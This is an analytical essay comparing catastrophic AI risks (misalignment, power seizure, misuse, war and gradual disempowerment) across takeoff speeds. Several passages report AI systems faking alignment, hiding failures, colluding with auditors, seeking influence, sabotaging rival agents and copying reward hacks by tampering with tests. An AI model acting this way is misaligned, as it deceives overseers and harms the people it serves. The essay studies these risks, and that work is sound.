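A faster takeoff can raise both risks. It makes takeover easier for whoever attempts it, which raises m and h, and it leaves less time for alignment work, which lowers a. Suppose that in a slow takeoff a is 90 percent, m is 30 percent and h is 10 percent. The risk is then 3 percent from misalignment and 9 percent from the controllers seizing power. If a fast takeoff lowers a to 70 percent and doubles m and h, the risks rise to 18 and 14 percent, so seizure of power becomes more likely even though it is no longer the larger risk.

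Other changes affect the two risks in different ways:

| Change | Risk from misaligned AI | Risk from the people in control |
|---|---|---|
| AI follows its controllers' orders more reliably | Falls | Rises |
| The leader gets further ahead in calendar time | Could go either way: more time for safety work, but fewer rival AIs to check the leader's | Rises |
| Independent auditors get better at finding hidden aims | Falls | Falls |
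| AI reliably puts the law above its controllers' orders | Falls | Falls, unless they can change the law |

Auditing helps with both secret loyalties and misalignment because a secretly loyal AI and a misaligned one pretending to be aligned look much the same from outside. An audit by the company's own staff would help less with secret loyalties, since the person who ordered them might also be in charge of the audit.

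The two risks can also occur in the same takeover. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone could stage a coup with AI that only appears to be loyal, and might hold power for a while before the AI removed them. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, later wrote about concentrated power for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Her *New 80k problem profile* mentions a complaint that most takeovers will involve both humans and AIs seeking power, so nobody will be able to tell at the time which kind is under way. A ranking should still count such a takeover only once. A reasonable rule is to put it under misalignment if the AI would probably have taken over without the human's help, and under seizure of power otherwise.

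## Weighing misuse and war when takeoff is slow

Misuse by outsiders requires powerful AI to be widely available, unlike a seizure of power by insiders, and a slow takeoff makes wide availability much more likely. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months. If that lag holds, outsiders will still be using AI from before the takeoff when a two-month takeoff ends, but they will spend nearly all of a ten-year takeoff with AI only four months behind the best.

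People often describe a slow takeoff as a long period in which many people have dangerous AI. The risk of misuse then depends on how many people have it, how likely each is to attempt an attack in a given year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how many years the period lasts.

### How small yearly risks add up

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Among millions of people, a few would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The danger depends on how many of them can act. He doubts that secrecy would help for long, because other scientists would rediscover the method, and a ban on nuclear physics would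 make people wonder what was being hidden.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He leaves open whether any such technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

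AI matters here because it could replace the team's skilled members. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says successful biological attacks are rare partly because the few people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death, one in 10,000 has the skills, and the two are unrelated. Of eight billion people, 8,000 have the motive and about one has both. If AI gives one person in 100 the necessary skills, the number with both rises to 80.

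To turn this into a risk, multiply the number of people or groups who could attack by the yearly chance that each one tries and by the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe. The result is the yearly hazard. If it stays constant, then:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−yearly hazard × years)

Suppose 1,000 groups could attack, each has a one in 1,000 chance of trying in any year, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then about 1 percent over one year, 2 percent over two years, and 18 percent over twenty. With 10,000 such groups, it would reach 18 percent in two years, so wide access can raise the risk as much as a long takeoff.

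Comparing a two-year takeoff with a twenty-year one assumes that the danger ends when takeoff ends. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open and later close, either because protection becomes affordable or because people lose the ability to make the weapon. AI far beyond human ability might provide that protection, for example by detecting a new germ within hours and designing a treatment. If it doesn't, people remain exposed after a fast takeoff, and takeoff speed makes much less difference to the total risk.

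### What improving defences would change

A constant hazard is also a pessimistic assumption for a twenty-year period, because people would have time to improve their defences. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every H years, the total over T years is:

1% × (H ÷ 0.69) × (1 − 2^(−T/H))

Putting this total in place of "yearly hazard × years" in the first formula gives these risks:

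| Yearly hazard | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Halves every ten years | 1.9% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Halves every five years | 1.7% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Halves every three years | 1.6% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

With a constant hazard, the extra 18 years add 16 percentage points of risk. If improving defences halve the hazard every five years, the extra years add about five points, and if they halve it every three years, fewer than three. At these rates, between a sixth and a third of the added risk remains. Most of the danger then comes early, so a ten-year takeoff is almost as risky as a twenty-year one.

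But this assumes that defences improve at the same pace however fast AI advances. If better defences come mainly from better AI, they will also arrive ten times more slowly in a takeoff that is ten times slower. The total risk is 0.7 percent in a two-year takeoff where the hazard halves every six months, and 6.5 percent in a twenty-year takeoff where it halves every five years. The hazard halves four times in both cases, but the total risk is nearly ten times higher in the slow takeoff. A slow takeoff helps most with defences that take people a fixed amount of time, such as building vaccine factories or replacing old computer systems.

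The hazard could also rise if AI helps attackers more than defenders. If it doubles every five years, the risk over twenty years is 66 percent. Whether the hazard rises or falls therefore matters even more than the length of the takeoff, and the direction differs between kinds of attack.

### Strong hacking skills in an open model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, shows how much dangerous ability can reach the public even when a developer tries to hold some back. Moonshot found that the model got better at breaking into software during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody had set out to teach it this. The ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the ordinary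 programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run commands of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

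| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, but it may matter more in long attacks. If an attack needed five such tasks in a row, and success on each were independent, the model trained on all the data would finish 61 percent of attacks, the released model 35 percent, and Kimi K3 less than 0.5 percent. Real attacks also involve finding a way into a network and moving through it unnoticed. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 got an average of 17 steps into a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

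Moonshot said it aimed not to advance the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That standard concerns only the highest ability anyone can get. The exposure formula also includes the number of holders, which publishing the weights increases even if the model is no better than one a company already rents out. A company that rents out its model can also ban a customer or tighten its safeguards. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) points out that a developer has much less control once the files are widely available. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, especially those who maintain old software that rarely gets a security check.

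These scores are better evidence about how quickly dangerous abilities spread than about the chance of a catastrophe. Hackers could do enormous damage without killing close to a tenth of humanity. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario in which a computer virus spreads from one country's banks to health care and defence around the world, tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services, and economies collapse. Even this would probably fall short of Grey and Segerie's threshold, unless it led to a famine or a war.

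### Whether defenders keep up

A long takeoff gives both attackers and defenders extra years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for optimism. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they think the main defences against misuse should be outside the models. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief after passwords. Email filters and browsers that block malicious sites can stop the theft, whoever or whatever wrote the message.

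Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. Google has already used language models to improve its tools for finding bugs in open-source software. Making models useless for such work would deprive defenders of them, while determined attackers could train their own.

However, slow adoption across the economy does not slow attackers down. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a hospital may need a budget, new staff and a plan for shutting down its old system. Slow adoption could therefore make things worse for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and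 small government agencies to be at real risk. They note that early internet worms and viruses briefly but completely upset the balance between attack and defence, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders recovered through better browsers, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak also thinks cybersecurity will probably favour defence in the end. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from adding features than from fixing flaws, and partly because small organisations can't afford staff to install updates and watch their networks. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can do both, and a small organisation such as a town hall can have AI agents guard its systems all night. Barak also argues that defenders with far more computing power than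 attackers can use it to find and close off attacks first. He accepts that attackers may adopt AI earlier. His view is consistent with an annual risk that rises for a few years and then falls, in which case a three-year takeoff would be more dangerous per year than a fifteen-year one.

He is less sure about biology. Attackers need materials, equipment and a way to spread the germ without getting caught, which is one reason biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks. But he thinks biological weapons may depend on information the most of any weapons of mass destruction, since many people may already be able to get the materials and equipment. Open models keep improving, so he expects companies will not always be able to block dangerous advice. Training models to refuse to give it would only "buy time" for better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks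 early and producing vaccines faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the risk of bioweapons is real", but they don't think AI changes what to do about it. Information about such weapons is already online, and they argue that the defenses that work against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work against attackers who use AI. That may be true of each attempt, but the number of attempts matters too. If AI makes attempts a hundred times as common, a new screening system that stops 99 percent of them only returns the number that get through to its previous level.

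Biology also gives attackers some advantages that they lack in computing. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange describes a RAND paper that found five asymmetries between attack and defence in biology, four of which favour attackers. One vial of a germ costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. Attackers can choose from more than 1,500 germs known to infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. A germ also copies itself and spreads, but factories have to make and ship every dose of a vaccine. Software companies, by contrast, can send a repair to a billion computers overnight. Someone who accepts the optimistic case for cybersecurity should therefore still assume that defences improve much more slowly in biology, where far more people could die.

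Narayanan and Kapoor would object to any such figures, because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis when there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. The objection is fair for the starting hazard of 1 percent, which is only an example, but the ratios depend less on that number. If the true starting hazard were 0.1 percent and defences didn't improve, the risk over twenty years would be about ten times the risk over two years, instead of nine times. If the hazard halved every three years, the ratio would still be less than three.

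### Why war needs its own estimate

The exposure formula works for misuse because a few people with very unusual motives can cause the harm, but war can start between governments with ordinary motives. Bostrom illustrates this difference with an imaginary technology that makes it safe to strike first. Hardly anyone would release a germ to end civilisation, but many leaders might attack if they thought that waiting would let their enemy destroy them.

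By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces, especially on submarines, that could survive an attack and hit back. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses whether AI could undo the resulting stability by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defences that let nothing through. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if they were backed by superintelligence. But a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may be just as quick to attack in a crisis as one that is right.

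If takeoff is slow and rivals are close, there are many years in which such a crisis could happen. Rendall and colleagues also expect AI to make each crisis harder to manage. Automated forces leave leaders less time to decide, and a weaker state might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments can't count AI ability the way they count missiles and aircraft, so each side may think it would win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had hacked its weapons.

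Martin ranks war above the other dangers he considers, including terrorism and totalitarian rule, because it has many precedents and clear ways to cause massive destruction. He calls his scores first impressions, and the researchers in a 2019 survey he used reported a median confidence of only two out of seven in their own estimates. *AI as Normal Technology* offers little reassurance about war because Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

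### Racing and the motive to strike

Governments may race to build AGI even if they would all be better off not racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the reasoning of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither of two states races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

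Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out most of the cost of racing. Suppose that any race, even by one state alone, creates a risk of war or lost control that costs both states 1.5. The payoffs are then:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −1.5 |
| **Race** | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A state now does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back, so what it does depends on what it expects of the other, much as Hanson warned in 2008 about total war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that any state faces such an opponent, since a state can influence its opponent through deterrence and cooperation.

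A state that thinks it is losing the race could also attack the leader's AI programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the incentive to do so arises if people *believe* AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. It is especially strong if the leader can't convincingly promise not to use that advantage for conquest.

A simple rule shows how the expected speed of takeoff affects the decision. Let q be the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if nobody stops it, D the harm the follower expects from being dominated, s the chance that a strike prevents this, and W the cost of the war. Striking looks worthwhile if

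s × q × D > W

Suppose D is 100, W is 30 and s is 50 percent. The follower then strikes only if q is above 60 percent. If the follower expects takeoff to last ten years, a rival's six-month lead may not seem very dangerous, and q might be 5 percent. If it expects takeoff to last two months, the same lead could look decisive, and q might be 80 percent.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would act on this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep their estimate of q low. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. If the expected cost of war rises to 60 in the example, a strike isn't worthwhile even when the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. But the United States risked nuclear war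 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly already going through an intelligence explosion.

### When the risk of war peaks

The simple mapping puts war mainly under slow takeoff with many projects. The motive for a preventive strike, however, is strongest when governments expect a fast one. What they expect and what happens can also differ:

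| | Governments expect a fast takeoff | Governments expect a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff is fast** | A strike beforehand, or as soon as the leader's AI visibly begins to leap ahead | Little motive beforehand, and perhaps too little time once they notice |
| **Takeoff is slow** | An arms race, and possibly a war over a lead that would never have been decisive | Ordinary crises spread over many years |

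Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic war is 0.5 percent when governments are calm about AI and 5 percent when they think a rival is about to pull far ahead. A calm ten-year takeoff then carries a 5 percent risk of war. Two fearful years before a fast takeoff carry a risk of nearly 10 percent, even if the takeoff itself is too quick for anyone to attack during it. If those two years instead fall in the middle of an otherwise calm ten-year takeoff, the total risk is 13 percent, and about 70 percent of it comes from those two years.

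The risk of war depends partly on what governments believe, so estimates of that risk should include the period before takeoff begins. A two-month takeoff leaves very little time for a war to start if we count from when AI can do the work of AI researchers, but there may be a great deal of time if we count from when a rival government first becomes convinced that AI is about to reach that point.

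Polarity also affects war differently from misuse. Misuse becomes more likely as hundreds or thousands of small groups get powerful AI, but two states are enough for a war. A third or fourth strong state adds pairs that could fight, though it may also weaken the motive to strike by making any one state less likely to dominate the rest. The most dangerous arrangement may be two states whose AI capabilities are close enough that they fear each other, when one seems about to pull far ahead.

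Taiwan makes this harder to avoid, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. The leader could try to lower the risk by hiding its progress, since a rival won't strike at an intelligence explosion it doesn't know about. But if the leader was not about to pull away, secrecy would also prevent it from proving that, and some espionage might then make both sides safer.

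## Weighing gradual loss of control among many AI systems

A slow takeoff with many leading projects gives terrorists and rival states more chances to do harm, but it doesn't remove the danger from misaligned AI. Researchers have described at least seven scenarios in which AI systems with aims that people would reject end up making the most important decisions. Five of the seven involve many AI systems, and AI improves gradually in four of those five.

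Two of the scenarios come from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) and two from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The scenarios differ in speed, polarity, and how the AI's aims go wrong. In *outer misalignment*, developers train an AI towards the wrong target and it pursues that target. In *inner misalignment*, the AI instead picks up an aim that nobody chose during training.

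| Scenario | Speed | AI systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence escapes its developers' control | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Critch's Flash Economy | Fast | Many | Outer: maximise production and trade |
| Critch's Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer: maximise production |
| Christiano's essay, part I | Slow | Many | Outer: improve whatever people can measure |
| A later story by Christiano | Slow | Many | Outer: make the world look good to human judges |
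| Christiano's essay, part II | Slow | Many | Inner: gain influence |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Slow | Many, then one | Outer or inner |

Anyone proposing a slow scenario has to explain why people would keep using AI systems that have misbehaved for years. The usual explanation is that those who stop fall behind. On the other hand, the AI systems in a slow scenario don't need to be as capable as those in a fast one, because people have already put them in charge of factories, banks and weapons. Steckler's point that armies keep most of their equipment out of AI's reach is therefore much weaker if takeoff lasts long enough for armies to automate.

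### Getting what people can measure

Part I of Christiano's essay starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. An AI can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it can't use this method to learn whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

Companies and governments would therefore give AI targets such as profit, reported crime or reported life satisfaction. At first, better numbers would mostly mean better results. But if preventing a crime takes ten hours of work and talking a victim out of reporting one takes an hour, an AI whose only target is fewer reports will talk victims out of reporting. Christiano expects that police AI will eventually hide failures and suppress complaints, and that AI advisers will convince investors their money is changing the world when it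 isn't.

People could correct the targets for a while, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for them. AI would then do that job too, with its own measurable targets. In Christiano's later story, a factory's AI colludes with the auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no real revenue behind it. People patch each such failure, which makes the next deception harder to see.

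Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Part II describes AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they behave well at first because people give more responsibility to well-behaved AI. Christiano is unsure how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that training would do so by default.

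These systems would be useful until society depended on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. After that, they would have less reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might cause the first failures, which would put other systems in situations unlike any in their training and make them fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. People could also lose control quietly, for example if a general gave an order and the army's machines ignored it.

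One weakness of this story is that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse. An AI that runs a large bank might prefer to help stop the others, though it would have less reason to if it expected people to take the bank back.

Christiano expects much the same problems if takeoff is fast enough, but inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world, and he thinks faster progress makes them worse. Takeoff speed therefore affects where misalignment appears more than whether training produces the wrong aims.

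### The Production Web and the Flash Economy

Critch's stories put more weight on competition. In the Production Web, AI researchers publish a way of combining language and planning abilities, and rival companies turn it into software that assists managers. The story then unfolds over several years:

1. Managers find that the software can do almost their whole job, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
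2. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. Together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, they no longer need the rest of the economy.
3. Software and robots replace the remaining workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous payoffs.
4. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators can no longer follow the money.
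5. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies harm consumers. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy.
6. When people finally agree that there is a problem, they depend on the companies' factories, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

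Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of losing their customers, but the ending stays the same. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who is in front. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't change the outcome if competition led another company to take its place.

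In The Flash Economy, this takes little more than a year. On day 1, a company releases free software that lets developers set up AI organisations to find and broker business deals. There are dozens of these organisations by day 60. By day 90, many can reliably predict how human institutions will behave, and many have started their own AI research. By day 150, they have deals with almost every major company. The AI organisations build free houses and run news sites that praise the new economy, so governments are slow to oppose them.

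Early in the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet between them to avoid a war. Each factory produces five more a day until its resources run out. Without that limit, a single factory would become about 60 million in ten days, leaving governments very little time to respond.

In this scenario takeoff is fast, but there is no single winner because the free release on day 1 gives everyone the software before anyone can build a lead. The AI organisations stay at peace with one another, as Hanson hoped competing AIs would, but their agreement doesn't protect people. Critch thinks self-copying factories might be more likely with many competitors than with one dominant AI, since competition favours whoever produces fastest.

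### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI setting out to take it. It distinguishes explicit forms of control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit control people have because institutions can't work without them, and AI could weaken both.

People influence the economy as workers and customers. If AI does their work more cheaply, they earn less and have less to spend. Companies then gain more from serving other companies, governments and whoever owns the AI.

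Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. Once AI systems write, select and respond to much of what circulates, ideas that harm people can keep spreading. Davidson is sceptical of the wider argument, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) he calls this a great point.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and fights its wars with robots has less reason to listen to its citizens. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical aberration that arose because states needed free and educated citizens to compete.

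Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying and the media. A public that has come to see rule by AI as normal is less likely to vote against it, and a government that relies on AI companies for revenue is less likely to restrain them.

The effect on timing could be large. If automation removed three percentage points of people's original influence in each of the three areas every year, people would lose all of it in about 33 years. If each area also lost, every year, a tenth of the average loss so far in the other two, people would lose all of it in the sixteenth year.

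The links can also work in people's favour. A government that still answers to voters could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for income while the government depended less on them. This economic solution would last only if the political problem didn't get worse.

Direct evidence is still limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives the first large-scale evidence that ordinary conversations with AI assistants can disempower users, and warns that users may get used to this gradually without noticing the costs. It leaves for later research how AI could narrow people's choices across society, which is a separate question because someone can rely too much on an assistant and still have a job, a vote and some savings.

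*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point. Gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI advances without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead to strikes, strict laws or civil war. Some of these would stop the loss of control, while others would replace it with a different catastrophe, which a ranking of risks should count under war.

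Most institutions couldn't hand over their work to AI during a two-month takeoff, just as militaries couldn't automate their armies that quickly. But if no single project wins, institutions could do so afterwards, with AI far more capable than any of their staff. A forecast of fast takeoff therefore rules out gradual loss of control only if it also implies that one AI or one group ends up in charge.

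### Whether loyal AI would protect people's influence

The main objection is that people would have AI too. If everyone had a loyal and capable AI representative, it could warn them about policies that would take away their influence, and it could bargain with companies and governments on their behalf. Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He also asks whether societies could deal with the problems as they appear, which may not be possible with an AI takeover or a coup. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

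Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that AI representatives for individuals are worth having, because otherwise only companies and states would be well represented. But he doesn't think they are enough without institutions that protect individuals' ability to act. He also says most economic solutions ignore where people's preferences come from. A loyal AI could pursue wishes that other AI systems had shaped. Duvenaud thinks even perfectly aligned personal AI would leave people in a race to the bottom.

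How much people lose in this race depends on how much staying in control slows them down. Suppose AI-run companies reinvest everything they earn, while human-controlled companies spend 5 percent on people's needs and reinvest the rest. By the time the AI-run companies have grown 10,000-fold, the human-controlled ones will have grown about 6,300-fold, so they will still own a large part of the economy. If waiting for human approval instead halves their growth rate, the human-controlled companies will have grown only 100-fold.

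Looking after people is therefore a small burden, but keeping them involved in every important decision may not be. This makes a comfortable population with little control over its future more plausible than the extinction at the end of Critch's stories. Whether that outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on where the threshold is set. By Grey and Segerie's definition, it could be existential if it were permanent, even if no one died.

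A government could remove the competitive penalty within its own borders by requiring every company to keep people in charge. Removing it between countries would require an international agreement. Two superpowers with honest AI advisers might reach one, since both would know that competition was leading to a loss of control. Twenty states would find it harder, just as governments have failed to do enough to stop climate change despite knowing about it for decades. Gradual loss of control therefore probably becomes more likely as the number of independent states near the lead grows.

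### When the same story has two labels

Both parts of Christiano's essay are stories about misalignment, because he presents them as what happens if developers fail at *intent alignment*, which means getting AI to try to do what its users want. Critch gives two explanations of the Production Web and considers both correct. One is that many AI systems and people each contributed to the disaster, which suggests giving every AI a strong preference for keeping people in charge. The other is that competition gradually excluded humans, which suggests reducing the competition.

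Other classifications leave out misalignment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents, and leaves open whether humans or AI systems are responsible. Many versions of this loss of control would be structural risks by Shah and colleagues' definition.

Some of the apparent shift from misalignment to structural risk in a slow takeoff may therefore come from relabelling the same scenarios. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers about existential risk. In their results, misalignment's share of that risk would fall from about half to about a third if only the scenario in part I of Christiano's essay were no longer counted as misalignment.

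A useful test is whether the outcome would still occur if every AI did what its user wanted. If so, the scenario belongs under gradual loss of control from structural causes, and otherwise under misalignment.

| Story | Would it still occur? | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence with its own aims | No | Misalignment |
| Christiano's essay, part II | No | Misalignment |
| Christiano's essay, part I | Partly, since some users only want better numbers | Mostly misalignment |
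| Critch's Production Web | Extinction probably not, but loss of control might | Depends on the ending |
| The argument of Kulveit and colleagues | Yes, in their view | Structural |

The Production Web scenario can be split into two problems. The first is misalignment. The companies' owners need oxygen too, so an AI chief executive that did what its board wanted would warn the board long before the air ran out. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque and come from training for productive business practices, so these AI systems are not simply doing what their owners want. The second problem is competition, which could cause boards to lose control even of obedient AI. If every board told its AI to ask for approval less often because rival boards were doing the same, each AI would be following orders, but each board might wish that they would all slow down.

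*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) supports the idea that obedience isn't enough. It studies AI assistants that help one user while someone else is nearby, and finds that they can reduce the bystander's *empowerment*, or ability to control their surroundings, without bad intent. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can bring about. If an assistant's actions leave a bystander able to bring about only two outcomes instead of eight, the bystander's empowerment falls from three bits to one, even though the user is satisfied.

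The test depends on what "wanted" means. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without initially knowing about the others. They soon began sabotaging one another, for example by locking accounts and running scripts that shut down the others' work. Each was following its instructions, but their users would hardly have wanted them to fight. Anthropic found that one model, Claude Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, so at least some of this behaviour can be fixed.

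The most useful reading of "wanted" is what the user would choose after an honest explanation of the likely consequences. On that reading, the sabotage counts as misalignment. The ranking should also specify who the user is, because an AI that serves a company's interests may not serve the interests of anyone who works there.

Many scenarios require both misaligned AI and strong competition, so removing either would prevent them. Under the test, these count as misalignment risks, and competition counts as a factor that makes misalignment more dangerous.

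### Whether many AI systems keep one another in check

In a world of many AI systems, the main hope is that when one misbehaves, the others will notice and stop it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies a closely related question, whether AI agents copy one another's cheating.

Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions banned tampering with the tests and writing code for particular test cases, and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke either ban to pass the faulty test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate session with an AI model. About 80 percent used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

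Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence that told teams that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. What agents saw in the record after that made an even larger difference:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
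|---|---|
| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, which fits Barak's observation that current models don't collude when one monitors another. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where it still showed other agents how to pass the test.

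Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest work. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one, though some neighbours may have cheated for the same reason rather than copied each other.

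Cheating didn't always carry over to other work. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

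These experiments concern programming tests, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they are weak evidence about whether AI systems would join a takeover. They are stronger evidence that developers can't judge how a group will behave by testing its members separately. Anderson draws a similar lesson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* from cases including the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

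Using models from several developers could slow the spread of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so including a few such agents in each team might help. But which models behave best may depend on the setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

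Agents can also fail together without copying one another. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make the same choice in the same situation. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. In another, agents managing a shared job queue all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. AI sellers in a simulated market matched one another's prices to the penny even without a private way to communicate, so competition disappeared.

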